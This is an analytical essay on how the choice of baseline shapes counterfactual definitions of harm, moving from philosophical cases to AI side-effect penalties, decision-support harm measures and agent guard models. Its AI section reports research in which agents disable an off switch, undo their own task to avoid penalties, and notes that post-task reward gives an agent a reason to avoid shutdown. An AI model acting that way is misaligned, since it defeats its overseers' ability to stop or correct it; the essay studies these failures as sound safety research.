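An evaluator can estimate what usually happens from records of tips, wages or survival rates, without first settling on a theory of rights. A statistical default also works for harm caused by forest fires, which have no duties to anyone. Beckers and colleagues point out that Richens and colleagues' reasons for choosing a default do not extend so easily to fires.

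A statistical default also fits some cases in which nobody owes anything. Zimmerman borrows an example from Daniel Lyons in which a donor who has given money to a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor has no obligation to give, and admitting more women may well be just, yet the threat looks coercive, and the college's position resembles the caddy's.

Harry Frankfurt's butcher case points the other way. If a seller's normal conduct sets the baseline, then a butcher who raises his price threatens his customers. Zimmerman agrees that this conclusion is wrong, and says that if a customer can get a better price elsewhere, the new price is merely unattractive. The donor and the butcher both propose to stop doing something they have usually done and never had to do, so a default based on their habits treats them alike. They seem to differ in how far the other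 party depends on the habit continuing. This dependence may also best explain the caddy case. If Robin has thrown away last year's clubs because new ones always come, then Batman's habit has created something close to an obligation, and the default is partly normative.

### Four tests of a statistical default

Widespread wrongdoing is the hardest test for a default based on what usually happens. If a slave's default is his usual level of well-being, and he is usually beaten, another beating leaves him at his default. H1 then fails, so the beating does not count as harm. Making the default the action the owner usually takes gives the same result, because he usually beats the slave and the default action never counts as harm. A default based on usual well-being also protects people who profit from wrongdoing. If a gang has collected $100 a week from a shop for years and the shopkeeper stops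 paying, the gang falls below its usual level, so the shopkeeper counts as having harmed it.

We could instead base the slave's default on how free people live. This gives the right verdict, but anyone who chooses that comparison does so because the slave ought to be free.

If the default is what usually happens, the evaluator must choose a reference class. Suppose Alice tips $10 on a $100 bill. Waiters get an average of $20 on such a bill across the city, $15 in this neighbourhood, and $8 in student cafés, of which this is one. Alice harms the waiter by $10, $5 or nothing, depending on which average is the default. All three averages are accurate, and the waiter belongs to all three groups. The evaluator must also choose a statistic. If the default is the median tip, up to half of all customers harm their waiters, however generous tipping becomes.

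People can also adapt to a bad state, which lowers a default based on their own past. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient whose medicine keeps her stable, at a utility of 0.5, without curing her. An operation would cure her completely, at a utility of 1, or kill her, with probability p. If her default is full health, minimising expected harm favours the operation whenever p is below one half. (They put the expected harms at 0.5 for the medicine and p for the operation. Their own formula, which compares each option with the other, gives 0.5(1 − p) and 0.5p, but the choice is the same.)

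They think that 0.5 is a reasonable default if the patient has been taking the medicine for some time and is used to it. Taking the medicine then does no harm, while the operation has an expected harm of 0.5p, so minimising harm favours the medicine. They welcome this result, because nobody should risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is certain.

The result is troubling because it holds for every p above zero. If the operation killed one patient in a million and cured everyone else, a doctor who only minimised harm would still leave this patient on the medicine for life. A new patient with the same disease, whose default is full health, would get the operation. Treating the two patients differently might be right if the long-term patient had come to value her condition. But if she has only stopped hoping for anything better, the default makes her resignation a reason not to operate.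 Weighing benefits as well as harms would change the decision, but leaving her half well would still count as harmless.

The last test concerns an agent that acts often enough to change what is usual. Suppose a payment app suggests the customary $20 tip on a $100 bill, then lowers the suggestion by $1 each month, and customers always follow it. After a year they tip $8. One waiter serves one such bill each month.

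| Default | Harm to the waiter over the year |
|---|---|
| This month's average tip | $0 |
| Last month's average tip | $12 |
| The average tip before the app | $78 |

The app harms nobody if the default is the current average, since every waiter gets the average. If the default is last month's average, each reduction counts as harm only in the month it happens. The full shortfall counts every month only if the default stays at the average from before the app. An evaluator who wants to count the $78 must therefore freeze the statistics at a date before the app affected them. This is sensible, but freezing them forever would also be odd, because customs change for good reasons. For example, a country might raise waiters' wages and abandon tipping.

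Defaults based on prediction depend on what the forecaster knows. Someone who knew Batman's intentions that morning would have predicted that Robin would get the clubs, so Robin's default would be to have them, and Batman would harm him by changing his mind. Someone who also foresaw the change of mind would have predicted that Robin would get nothing, so Batman would do no harm. If the forecast were perfect, nobody would end up worse off than predicted, so nothing would count as harm. A useful predictive default therefore has to exclude some facts, including the agent's own act and perhaps the agent's bad habits, and data alone do not determine which ones.

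### Comparing people with how they were before

Some of these difficulties disappear if the comparison is with the victim's own past instead of with other people. In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) holds that an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than she was before. This is a version of the causal account of harming, and other versions also define harming as causing someone to be worse off but differ in what "worse off" means. Zhou leaves open which theory of causation is correct and relies on ordinary judgements about causes. The account covers harm in some respect, so an event can harm a person in one way while helping her overall.

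The account can keep much of Beckers and colleagues' definition. It sets the default utility, d, to the person's utility just before the event, and keeps some requirement that the event caused the loss. Batman's fatal heart attack then harms him, since he was alive a moment earlier. Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the clubs, because Robin is no worse off than he was that morning, and we can reach this verdict without judging what is customary or what Robin is entitled to. The slave's beating harms him however many times he has been beaten before, provided that we compare his condition with what it was an hour earlier.

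But the American waiter without a tip has as much money as he had before Alice sat down, so on this account she has not harmed him, and neither has anyone else who fails to tip. Some people would accept that. It is harder to accept that an owner does not harm a child by keeping her in slavery from birth. She was never better off, so keeping her enslaved does not make her worse off than before. The same is true of a child whose parents never let her learn to read. Zhou argues that the account survives the objections that critics consider fatal, but a defender has to either say that these children suffer no harm or compare them with something other than their own past.

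"Before" is also ambiguous. A customer who pays for clubs that the clerk then refuses to hand over is worse off than before he paid, but no worse off than a minute before the refusal, when he had neither the money nor the clubs. Zhou's definition refers to an event, and the refusal is a different event from the payment. To count the refusal as harm, we must say that the customer already had a valuable right to the clubs and lost it. The description of his earlier state then includes an entitlement.

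### The case for using what people are owed

A normative default gives the right verdict on the slave directly, since nobody may beat him, and on the dishonest shop, since the customer has paid. The baseline also does not drop when a wrong becomes common. Alan Wertheimer is the best-known defender of a moral baseline for coercion. According to the encyclopedia's entry, he holds that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which he often understands as a violation of her rights. He also holds that a threat coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. His approach follows the way American courts reason about contracts, plea bargains and consent to medical treatment.

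Justified harm is a problem for the view that the default is what a person is owed. The encyclopedia's entry notes that moral accounts of coercion have a similar problem when the coercion is justified, as in law enforcement. If a court rightly fines a thief $500, he keeps everything that others owe him, so on this view he is at his default and the fine does not harm him. Most people would say that the fine does harm him, and that this is why the court needs a good reason to impose it.

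An evaluator can avoid the problem by distinguishing what a person is ordinarily entitled to from what she is entitled to all things considered. The thief is ordinarily entitled to keep his $500, but the court has overriding reasons to take it. If his default is the ordinary entitlement, the fine is a justified harm.

### The circularity objection

Someone who uses a normative default seems to argue in a circle. The argument has five steps.

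1. When an act is wrong, part of the explanation is often that it harms someone.
2. With a normative default, an act harms someone only if it leaves her with less than others owe her.
3. What others owe her depends on which ways of treating her would be wrong.
4. So whether an act harms her depends partly on whether it is wrong to treat her that way.
5. A fact cannot help to explain something on which it already depends. So harm, defined with a normative default, cannot help to explain why the act is wrong.

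Zimmerman makes a closely related argument about coercion. Nozick holds that a worker who must choose between a badly paid job and starvation chooses voluntarily as long as everyone else has acted within their rights. Zimmerman argues that we would then have to settle whether capitalism is just before we could know whether it coerces workers, and by then nobody would care whether it does. Yet people on both sides of the dispute over capitalism have treated coercion as relevant to whether the system is acceptable. He thinks they are right to, since coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom.

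He also objects to accounts with two baselines, such as Nozick's. If coercion sometimes means a departure from what is usual and sometimes a departure from what is right, its wrongness needs two separate explanations. The objection also applies to harm under Nozick's rule, which sets the default by habit for the caddy and by entitlement for the customer of the dishonest shop.

An older exchange, which Zimmerman mentions in a note, shows why the objection is plausible. The philosopher Eric D'Arcy held that something counts as a consequence of a person's not acting only if people in her position ordinarily do act, or ought to. This is in effect a choice between a statistical and a normative default for omissions. John Harris replied with the case of a drunk man who falls face down in a puddle while a bystander could easily help. On his view, the bystander has a duty to help because the man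 will die otherwise, so the duty is not what makes the death a consequence of failing to help. If Harris is right, the harm to the man explains the duty, and the duty cannot be what makes it harm.

The most effective reply is to deny step 3 for a large class of cases. The customer is entitled to the clubs because he bought them, and anyone can establish that he paid without knowing whether it would be wrong to keep the clubs from him. The explanation is therefore not circular: the payment explains the entitlement, the entitlement explains the shortfall, and the shortfall explains the wrong. Promises, job descriptions and clinical guidelines can also be established without first judging what is wrong. Halpern and Hitchcock relied on this when they used a departmental rule about pens to rank the professor's taking of a pen.

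This reply is much weaker for rights that do not come from a transaction, such as the slave's right not to be beaten. The most natural explanation of that right is that beatings harm people. That explanation is circular if the right sets the default and the default makes the beating a harm. We could instead say that people have the right because beatings hurt, since pain can be described without mentioning harm or rights. But then the pain already explains why the beating is wrong, and it is not clear what calling the beating a harm adds.

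Another reply is that steps 3 and 4 may not be about the same moral fact as step 1. Suppose a mechanic breaks a promise to repair a customer's car because he has to drive an injured man to hospital. The customer had an ordinary claim to the repair and lost something by not getting it, so the broken promise harmed her, but it was not wrong. An ordinary claim can therefore set the default without settling whether the act is wrong. There is no circle as long as step 1 concerns acts that are wrong all things considered. This is a good answer to the objection as stated, but Harris's question remains, because an ordinary claim to rescue presumably also rests on what happens to people who aren't rescued.

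Beckers and colleagues, who treat harm as morally neutral, would probably reject step 1 because they don't need harm to explain wrongness. But their notion of harm is harder to keep neutral when the default comes from entitlements. Such a default would also make a rule against harm nearly empty, because "do not harm people" would mean little more than "do not give people less than you owe them". A court could still use the calculation to establish whether the act caused the shortfall and how large it was, but the calculation would not help anyone unsure what people owe each other.

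Zimmerman's own baseline, as the encyclopedia's entry describes it, is the situation the recipient would face without special interference from the person making the proposal. It depends on neither statistics nor rights. If an employer offers starvation wages on an island and stops the workers from building boats, the baseline is the situation in which they could leave. Applied to harm, this baseline gives plausible results in most of the cases above. Without Batman, the caddy would have no new clubs, so Batman does him no harm. Without the shop, the customer would have kept his money, so the clerk harms him whether or not the shop usually cheats. The stranger would have drowned without the passer-by, so the passer-by does not harm him. The slave would not be beaten without the owner, so the beating harms him.

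The no-interference baseline handles cases badly when one person depends on another. For example, a doctor might forget to give medicine to a patient in her charge. If we remove only the doctor, the patient still gets no medicine, so the doctor did no harm. If we assume the hospital would have assigned somebody else, she harmed the patient. The choice between these comparisons seems to depend on her having taken on the patient's care, which is a fact about her duties. So the baseline still needs some moral information, though less than a rights-based default.

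### The five patients who need Billy's organs

Entitlements matter most in the example of Billy, the healthy passer-by whose organs would save five dying patients. Beckers and colleagues choose everyone's current state of health as the default, which protects Billy only if that state includes each patient's impending death. We can use H1 and H2 to work out how low the patients' default has to be.

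Let X = 1 if the hospital takes the organs and X = 0 if it refuses. Death has utility 0 and full health has utility 1. Suppose the patients' current state, alive but seriously ill, has utility 0.4. The hospital refuses, and all five patients die.

H2 holds for each patient. If X were set to 1, she would have lived, so the refusal caused her death rather than her recovery, and recovery is better for her. Whether the refusal harms her therefore depends on H1, which requires her actual utility of 0 to be below her default d. When H1 holds, the harm to her is d, as it was for each death that a treatment caused. Taking the organs would harm only Billy, by 1.

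| Default for each patient | Does H1 hold? | Harm of refusing | Harm of taking the organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untreated course of the illness, d = 0 | No | 0 | 1 |
| Her present state, d = 0.4 | Yes | 5 × 0.4 = 2 | 1 |
| Full health, d = 1 | Yes | 5 | 1 |

Minimising total harm favours killing Billy whenever d is above 0.2, which is only a fifth of the utility of full health. Refusing harms no one only if d is 0.

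The effect of the fairness penalty, which Beckers and colleagues offer as a second protection, depends on which people the model includes. An evaluator lists groups in advance, perhaps including every group of up to five people, and adds a penalty α to any policy under which the average harm within a listed group exceeds the average across everyone by more than β. Suppose each patient's default is full health, β is 0.5, and the model contains only these six people. If the hospital takes the organs, Billy suffers a harm of 1 against an average of 0.17, so the penalty applies. If it refuses, the five patients suffer a harm of 1 each against an average of 0.83, so the penalty doesn't apply, and any α above 4 protects Billy.

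But if the model contains everyone in a city of a million, the average harm is close to zero under both policies, so the five patients are also a group bearing far more than the average. The penalty then applies to both choices, and the decision again depends on total harm, which is 5 for refusing and 1 for taking the organs. With that default, the penalty protects Billy only if the model leaves out most of the city.

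So the protection has to come mainly from the patients' default, and a statistical default provides it only if we choose the right statistics. If we use people in general, who are alive and fairly healthy, d is high. People with failing organs and no donor usually die, so using them gives d = 0. The patients' own past gives a high default, since they were once healthy. A forecast gives d = 0 in an ordinary city. But if the hospital regularly kidnapped passers-by, a forecaster would predict that the patients would get their transplants, and refusing to kidnap Billy would then count as harming all five.

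A normative default is 0 whether or not the hospital has such a habit, because the patients have no claim on Billy's organs. It can also distinguish this case from one in which a consenting donor has left five suitable organs to these patients and the hospital lets the organs spoil. In that case the patients have a claim, so their default is a successful transplant, and the hospital harms each of them by 1. If the default were 0 for everyone with organ failure, this would not count as harm.

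This success is open to the circularity objection. Refusing harms nobody because the patients have no claim on Billy's organs, and the most obvious reason they have no claim is that killing him for them would be wrong. A defender can avoid the circularity by starting from Billy's ownership of his body, much as the customer's claim started from a sale. But Billy never acquired his body in a transaction, and a surgeon who thought that five lives outweighed his ownership would set the patients' default higher, so the calculation would then favor operating.

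## Defaults stipulated by the designers of AI systems

Customs change, and people disagree about what they owe each other. A designer can avoid both problems by choosing a default before the system acts and writing it into the program. This stipulated default may copy a custom or a right, but it applies because somebody chose it, and it stays the same until somebody changes it. If a hospital had fixed the default of the five transplant patients at 0, a surgeon who disagreed would have to get the rule changed before she could use a higher default in the calculation.

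AI researchers were stipulating baselines several years before the 2022 definitions of harm. They wanted to stop trained agents from causing damage that their designers had not thought to forbid.

### Sushi and a vase on a conveyor belt

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to mention the vase in its path. Nobody could list everything that the robot should leave alone, so some researchers subtract a penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this amount at each step:

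r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compare three baselines:

- Starting state: the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction from the start: the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
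- Stepwise inaction: the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, but had done everything before that.

For d, they propose relative reachability, which is the average over all states z of

max{0, R(s′; z) − R(s; z)}

R(s; z) measures how easily the agent can reach state z from state s. It is 1 if the agent is already in z, gets smaller as z takes more steps to reach, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. Breaking a vase puts every state with a whole vase out of reach, so the penalty is large. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) instead compares how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. The reasoning is that an agent still able to pursue arbitrary goals can often pursue the one its designer should have given it.

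The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a vase towards the end, where it will break, and an agent earns 50 points for lifting the vase off. The agent loses 1 point for every step in which the vase's condition (whole or broken) differs from the baseline. The episode lasts 20 steps, and a vase left on the belt breaks after three. The agent lifts the vase off at step 1, then either leaves it alone or puts it back at step 2. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent instead loses 1 point for any action that changes whether the vase will eventually break.

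| Baseline | Score if the agent leaves the vase off the belt | Score if it puts the vase back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 | 34 |
| Inaction from the start | 32 | 48 |
| Stepwise inaction | 49 | 48 |

If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken at step 3. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent therefore loses a point at every later step while the vase is whole. It scores highest by collecting its reward and then letting the vase break, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

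Using the starting state as the default avoids offsetting but creates another problem. If a dish of sushi is on a conveyor belt with a hungry person waiting at the end, the agent is penalized when the person eats it, because the sushi was uneaten at the start. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish away. Stepwise inaction avoids both problems because it penalizes the agent only for what its latest action changes.

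Krakovna and colleagues tested these predictions in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. They scored behaviour from 0 (the failure) to 1 (what the designer wanted). With the starting state as baseline, agents using relative reachability took the sushi and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With inaction from the start as baseline, agents using the standard version of relative reachability put the vase back and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. In both cases, a penalty meant to make the agent safer made it behave worse. A variant that penalised only irreversible losses did not lead to offsetting, because taking a vase off a belt loses nothing for good. With stepwise inaction as baseline, agents behaved well in both worlds whichever measure they used.

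These results probably overstate how well the method works. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on the designer's true preferences, which real designers wouldn't have in a form a program could score. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. Agents with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone. Agents with the inaction-from-the-start baseline disabled it if the penalty counted only losses of reachability or attainable utility, but not if it also counted gains. The researchers have no result of their own for stepwise inaction because the recursive method they used for that baseline did not work in this environment.

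### Doing nothing in a moving car

Stepwise inaction assumes that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. The default-action formula gives the same result. If a smooth journey has utility 1, a journey with spilled coffee 0.95 and a crash 0, the harm of the spill is max{0, 0 − 0.95} = 0. A scraped door or a broken wrist would also count as harmless, as long as the passenger ended up better off than in a crash.

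Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that a default of inaction from the start fails in the same way if the agent takes over the wheel from a human at speed. A better default, such as following the road, could fix this, but a designer has to write it separately for each task. Lindner and colleagues say that writing a safe policy from expert knowledge takes a long time and is not always feasible. They consider finding safe defaults for tasks that need continuous control an open problem.

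Stepwise inaction also removes the agent's incentive to prevent harm from its own earlier actions. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. Lindner and colleagues want a baseline that would encourage this kind of undoing but discourage the kind that breaks the vase on the belt. They distinguish the two cases by arguing that opening the door is only a means to the task, whereas the survival of the vase on the belt is a consequence of completing it. That seems right, but a program can apply the distinction only if the designer has specified the purpose of the task.

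Krakovna and others later suggested allowing all undoing and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent unwanted undoing could lead the agent to ignore damage that occurs after the task is finished. Many tasks also have no clear finishing point, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off.

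They also describe a problem with any inaction baseline in a world where small causes have large effects. A robot that walks across a field changes the weather a little, so after some time everything differs from the world in which it stood still. If the penalty's weight, β, is large, the robot does best by never moving. If β is small enough to let it move, the penalty may be too weak to prevent damage, because the measure counts a changed cloud pattern and a hurricane as the same kind of deviation.

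Later research still uses designated baselines. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, penalise an agent according to how much weaker overseers' ratings of its proposed action differ from their ratings of a baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring.

### The expert working alone

When a system advises a person, the designer can use that person's unaided decision as the default. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give an expert a shortlist of labels for an image and require her to choose from it. A threshold sets the length of the shortlist, from a single label to all of them. A shortlist can help her by removing tempting wrong answers, but it can leave out the right one.

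The system does harm when the expert would have been right alone and is wrong with the shortlist. Let y be the true label, ŷ the expert's own answer and Ŷ the answer she would have given using the system. The harm is the expected value of

max{0, 1{ŷ = y} − 1{Ŷ = y}}

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. This is close to the formula of Richens and colleagues with the expert's unaided answer as the default action. But Richens and colleagues start from what happened with the system in use and ask what the expert would have done without it. Straitouri and colleagues start from what the expert did alone and ask what the system would have changed, so a hospital could estimate the harm before exposing any patient to it.

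Estimating the harm requires an assumption, and the stronger of the two in the paper is that shortening a list of labels never turns a right answer into a wrong one, provided that the true label stays on it. Suppose an expert labels 77 of 100 images correctly on her own, and the shortlist would omit the true label for 3 of those 77. Under this assumption, the system causes harm in exactly those 3 cases, so the harm is 3%.

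No experiment can check that assumption, because nobody answers the same question both with and without help under identical conditions. The weaker assumption is that shortening a list never lowers the success rate for images of a given kind, as long as the true label stays on it. An experiment can check this, but even if it holds, the shortlist might spoil up to 20 right answers while correcting 20 wrong ones. We can conclude only that the harm lies between 3% and 23%.

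Straitouri and colleagues applied the method to 32,431 labels that 145 people had given to noisy photographs, and to 194,407 labels that 2,751 people had given using shortlists. Assuming the stronger condition, they found that every threshold except the one that shows all the labels caused some harm. The method usually found thresholds that kept harm below a chosen limit, though it also rejected some that would have met the limit. The most accurate systems exceeded a limit of 1%. A designer who sets that limit therefore has to accept more mistakes overall to avoid taking right answers away from experts who already had them.

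Under this default, the system can never harm someone whom the expert would have misjudged without it. Showing every label counts as harmless, even if a shorter list would have prevented hundreds of errors. The default can also change over time, as the customary tip did under the payment app. If experts who rely on the system for years become worse at working alone, the measured harm falls without any improvement in the system. Here too, an evaluator would need figures from before the experts began using the system.

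### A reference treatment

The definition of harm in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares two actions at a time and also has a default, the action that does worse on average. In the paper's example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the decisions surgery is worse for the patient than medication. If everyone has surgery first and medication second, the total falls to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

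To find such policies, the method subtracts β times the harm rate from each outcome and trains on the adjusted numbers. The designer specifies the reference action in advance, and the method compares every recorded action with it, including actions that do worse on average. In practice, the designer's choice of reference therefore replaces the rule about averages.

The harm rate also depends on the correlation ρ between a patient's outcomes under the two actions, and no data can determine ρ. Suppose the better action has an average outcome of 6, the reference action has an average of 5, and both have a standard deviation of 2. If outcomes are normally distributed, the harm rate is about 36% when ρ is 0, about 31% when ρ is 0.5, and zero when ρ is 1.

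The paper tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. It sorted the drug combinations into four groups, numbered 0 to 3, and used group 0 as the reference. Higher outcomes are better. The ranges cover three values each of β and ρ.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Penalises harm | 4.901 to 5.701 | 0.065 to 0.130 |
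| Past treatment decisions in the data | 3.345 | 0.383 |

The penalty cut the harm rate by between a half and three quarters and the outcome by between 6% and 19%. The paper describes the outcomes as comparable, which is generous for a 19% reduction. Both alternatives look much better than past practice. But all these harm rates are relative to group 0, and the paper gives no clinical reason for choosing that group. Group 0 pools several drug combinations that happened to have low code numbers, so it does not represent the absence of treatment. The figures might look quite different with group 3 as the reference, and the analysis would be easy to rerun that way.

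### Doing the job properly

Under an inaction baseline, an agent cannot do harm by doing nothing. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, takes nearly the opposite view. It presents a guard model that classifies records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and a taxonomy of ten kinds of real-world harm. One of these, "Functional & Opportunity Harm", covers an agent's failure to perform its intended function, including inaction, poor performance and missed opportunities. If an agent delays booking a flight until the cheap fare is gone, this is harm under the taxonomy, even though the user is no worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

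The taxonomy doesn't name a baseline, but a missed opportunity is a harm only in comparison with taking it, so the implied default appears to be an agent that does its whole job correctly. The scope of that job depends on how the designer describes the product. Batman keeping his golf clubs would not count as a harm, since supplying Robin with clubs is not his function, but almost any unhelpful answer from a program sold as a general assistant could.

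The laboratory tested its guard models on 500 records involving tools that did not appear in the training data. Half of the records were unsafe. The best guard model judged 92.8% of the records correctly, against 90.0% for GPT-5.2, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. Identifying the kind of harm was harder. Versions trained on the taxonomy chose the right category for 57.6% to 59.2% of the unsafe records, and no general-purpose model did better than 38.0%.

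The test labels came from four AI models, which disagreed about whether the agent had been safe in 227 of the 500 records. Two human experts then reviewed each disputed record, partly to remove "false positives caused by capability limitations". This is hard to reconcile with a taxonomy that counts poor performance as harm. The written categories imply a default of full performance, but the reviewers seem to have used a default closer to what the agent was capable of. With no stated baseline, we can't tell how many of the 227 disagreements were about what the agent did and how many were about what to compare it with.

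### For and against fixing the default in advance

The main advantage of a stipulated default is that people can know it beforehand. A developer can test a system against it before release, and the people affected can object to it before anyone is hurt. Two hospitals using the same system will also get the same verdict on the same case. To check a shortlist system, an auditor needs only the true labels, the experts' own answers and the shortlists, and under the stronger assumption can count the harms by hand. A side-effects penalty is harder to audit, because the auditor must also simulate a world in which the agent did nothing.

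Stipulating a default also avoids the circularity objection to normative defaults, at least while the program is running, because the calculation uses no judgement about wrongdoing. But if the default was arbitrary, the fact that an act left someone below it is a poor reason to think that the act was wrong. A doctor who learned that a policy harmed 27% of the HIV patients relative to group 0 would want to know why group 0 was the default before she changed any prescriptions.

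Designers also have an interest in choosing a lenient default. Suppose a company sells triage software that sends 90 of every 1,000 patients to the wrong department. Nurses working alone would misdirect 60 of those 90 and nobody else, while the company's previous version would misdirect all 90 and another 30. If the default is the nurses' decisions, the new version harms 30 patients in every 1,000. If the default is the previous version, it harms nobody, and the company can truthfully report that. A rule that lets the designer choose the default therefore needs some check, such as having the hospital choose the comparison or requiring the company to publish results for more than one.

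Unforeseen cases are harder to guard against. "Do nothing" was a sensible default for a cleaning robot but became dangerous in a car. A default that compares the software with an expert working alone can't be applied when a clinic uses the software overnight with no expert on duty. Evaluators could reserve the right to change the default in such cases, but people would then have less notice of what counts as harm, and designers would have another chance to pick a comparison that favors them. It seems reasonable to let evaluators change the default for future cases but judge past ones by the old default, unless it was plainly unsafe.

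Stipulating a default works best for a narrow task with a recorded alternative, such as an expert labelling the same images. An agent that can act almost anywhere meets too many situations for one default to fit them all. A designer who writes a separate default for each kind of situation has to make many more judgements about what is acceptable.

### The law and the word "harm"

A legislature could take this choice from designers by defining harm, or at least naming a baseline. The European Union has not clearly done so. Straitouri and colleagues count more than 35 uses of "harm" in the AI Act and read it as implying that the term needs careful definition. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but its list of definitions does not include harm. A company assessing the risk of its triage software still has to decide whether to compare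 it with the nurses, the previous version or a service that makes no mistakes.

Defining harm for every product the Act covers would be difficult, because a default that suits triage would not suit a car or a payment app. A more modest rule would require each company to state which baseline it used and who chose it. The company in the example could still report that its new software harms nobody, but readers would see that it had compared the software only with the previous version.

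## How the verdict on an AI action changes with the default

When a company states which default it used, readers still don't know how much that choice affected the verdict. An evaluator can find out by recalculating the verdict with other defaults. In some cases the verdict changes at a particular value of the default. In others it stays the same under every default, because the parties disagree about something else.

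### Medication or surgery

Suppose a hospital's program recommends whichever treatment has the lower expected harm. A patient's medicine keeps her at a utility of 0.5. Surgery would cure her, for a utility of 1, or kill her with probability p, for a utility of 0. When p is below one half, the two defaults that Beckers and colleagues considered, 0.5 and 1, lead to different recommendations, so the recommendation must change at some default between them.

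Some patients would survive surgery and some would die, and nobody knows beforehand which group a patient is in. For a default d between 0.5 and 1, the definition gives these harms:

- Medication for a patient who would have survived surgery: min(d, 1) − 0.5 = d − 0.5.
- Medication for a patient who would have died in surgery: 0, since the alternative was worse.
- Surgery for a patient who survives: 0.
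- Surgery for a patient who dies: min(d, 0.5) − 0 = 0.5.

The expected harm is therefore (d − 0.5)(1 − p) for medication and 0.5p for surgery. The two are equal, and the verdict flips, when d = 0.5/(1 − p), which is about 0.556 if p is 0.1.

| Default d | Expected harm of medication | Expected harm of surgery | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | Medication |
| 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.05 | Medication |
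| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.05 | Surgery |
| 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.05 | Surgery |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Surgery |

The flip point rises with the operation's risk, p. It is 0.505 when p is 0.01, 0.667 when p is 0.25, and 1 when p is 0.5. When p is above 0.5, medication is less harmful at every default.

For a default of 1, Beckers and colleagues give figures of 0.5 and p, which leave out the cap set by the available alternative. At any default d, this omission adds p(d − 0.5) to both options, so it changes neither the ranking nor the flip point.

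This is because, whenever no variables are frozen, the option with the lowest expected harm is the one with the highest average capped utility, meaning utility with anything above d reduced to d. The harm an option does to a patient is the highest capped utility she could have had minus the capped utility she gets, and the highest she could have had is the same whichever option the hospital picks. Here medication averages 0.5 and surgery averages d(1 − p).

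A default utility works as a ceiling above which extra wellbeing stops counting. If the ceiling is at or above the best possible outcome, minimising harm ranks actions the same way as maximising expected utility. With only two outcomes, as in the comparison of treatments 1 and 2, the default changes the size of the harms but not the ranking. It can affect the choice of treatment only when partial recovery is also possible.

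### A tumour that the system missed

Beckers and colleagues also describe a system that looks for tumours in brain scans. It is more accurate overall than human readers, but it sometimes overlooks a tumour that a surgeon could have removed. In one case, the system misses a patient's tumour, he dies without surgery, and his family and the hospital dispute whether he was harmed. The hospital may accept that he would probably have lived if a person had read the scan, but still argue that using the system is the best policy and that we should compare his death only with what could have happened under that policy.

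They suggest treating this as a disagreement about the default, but give no numbers. Suppose death has utility 0, life after surgery has utility 1, and the system finds 94 of every 100 operable tumours. H2 holds because the patient would have lived if the system had flagged the tumour. The harm equals the default utility, d.

| Default for the patient | d | Did missing the tumour harm him? |
|---|---|---|
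| Life after surgery, as with a correct human reading | 1 | Yes, by 1 |
| The average result for such patients under the system | 0.94 | Yes, by 0.94 |
| What the system gives a patient with exactly this scan | 0 | No |

Only the last default helps the hospital, but if the patient's default is death, then even a careless surgeon who killed him would not have harmed him. The same problem arose when Betty's default was drowning.

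I think the hospital's argument makes more sense as a claim about the alternatives. If the program always reads the same scan the same way, it had only one possible output under the policy, and H2 fails because there is no other output to switch to. But the car manufacturer argued the same way, listing only the options that its own software had.

The hospital has a better argument for the policy as a whole. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients with operable tumours, human readers would miss 100 and the system misses 60, including 35 that the human readers would also miss. Compared with human reading, the system then leads to the deaths of 25 patients and saves 65. The hospital is right that it should use the system, and the family is still right that the system harmed this patient. A regulator deciding whether to license the system needs the first finding, and a court deciding whether to compensate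 the family needs the second.

### Ending the life of a patient in great pain

People disagree about whether a doctor who euthanises a patient in great pain harms the patient. Beckers and colleagues again attribute the disagreement to different defaults. Suppose the patient gives a utility of 0.1 to living on in this pain, 0.3 to death and 0.8 to living with the pain under control.

If the doctor's only alternative was to let the pain continue, H2 fails because that alternative was worse than death, so the doctor did no harm whatever the default is. The default matters only if the doctor could also have controlled the pain.

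| Default, if the doctor could have controlled the pain | d | Does euthanasia harm the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Living with the pain under control | 0.8 | Yes, by 0.5 |
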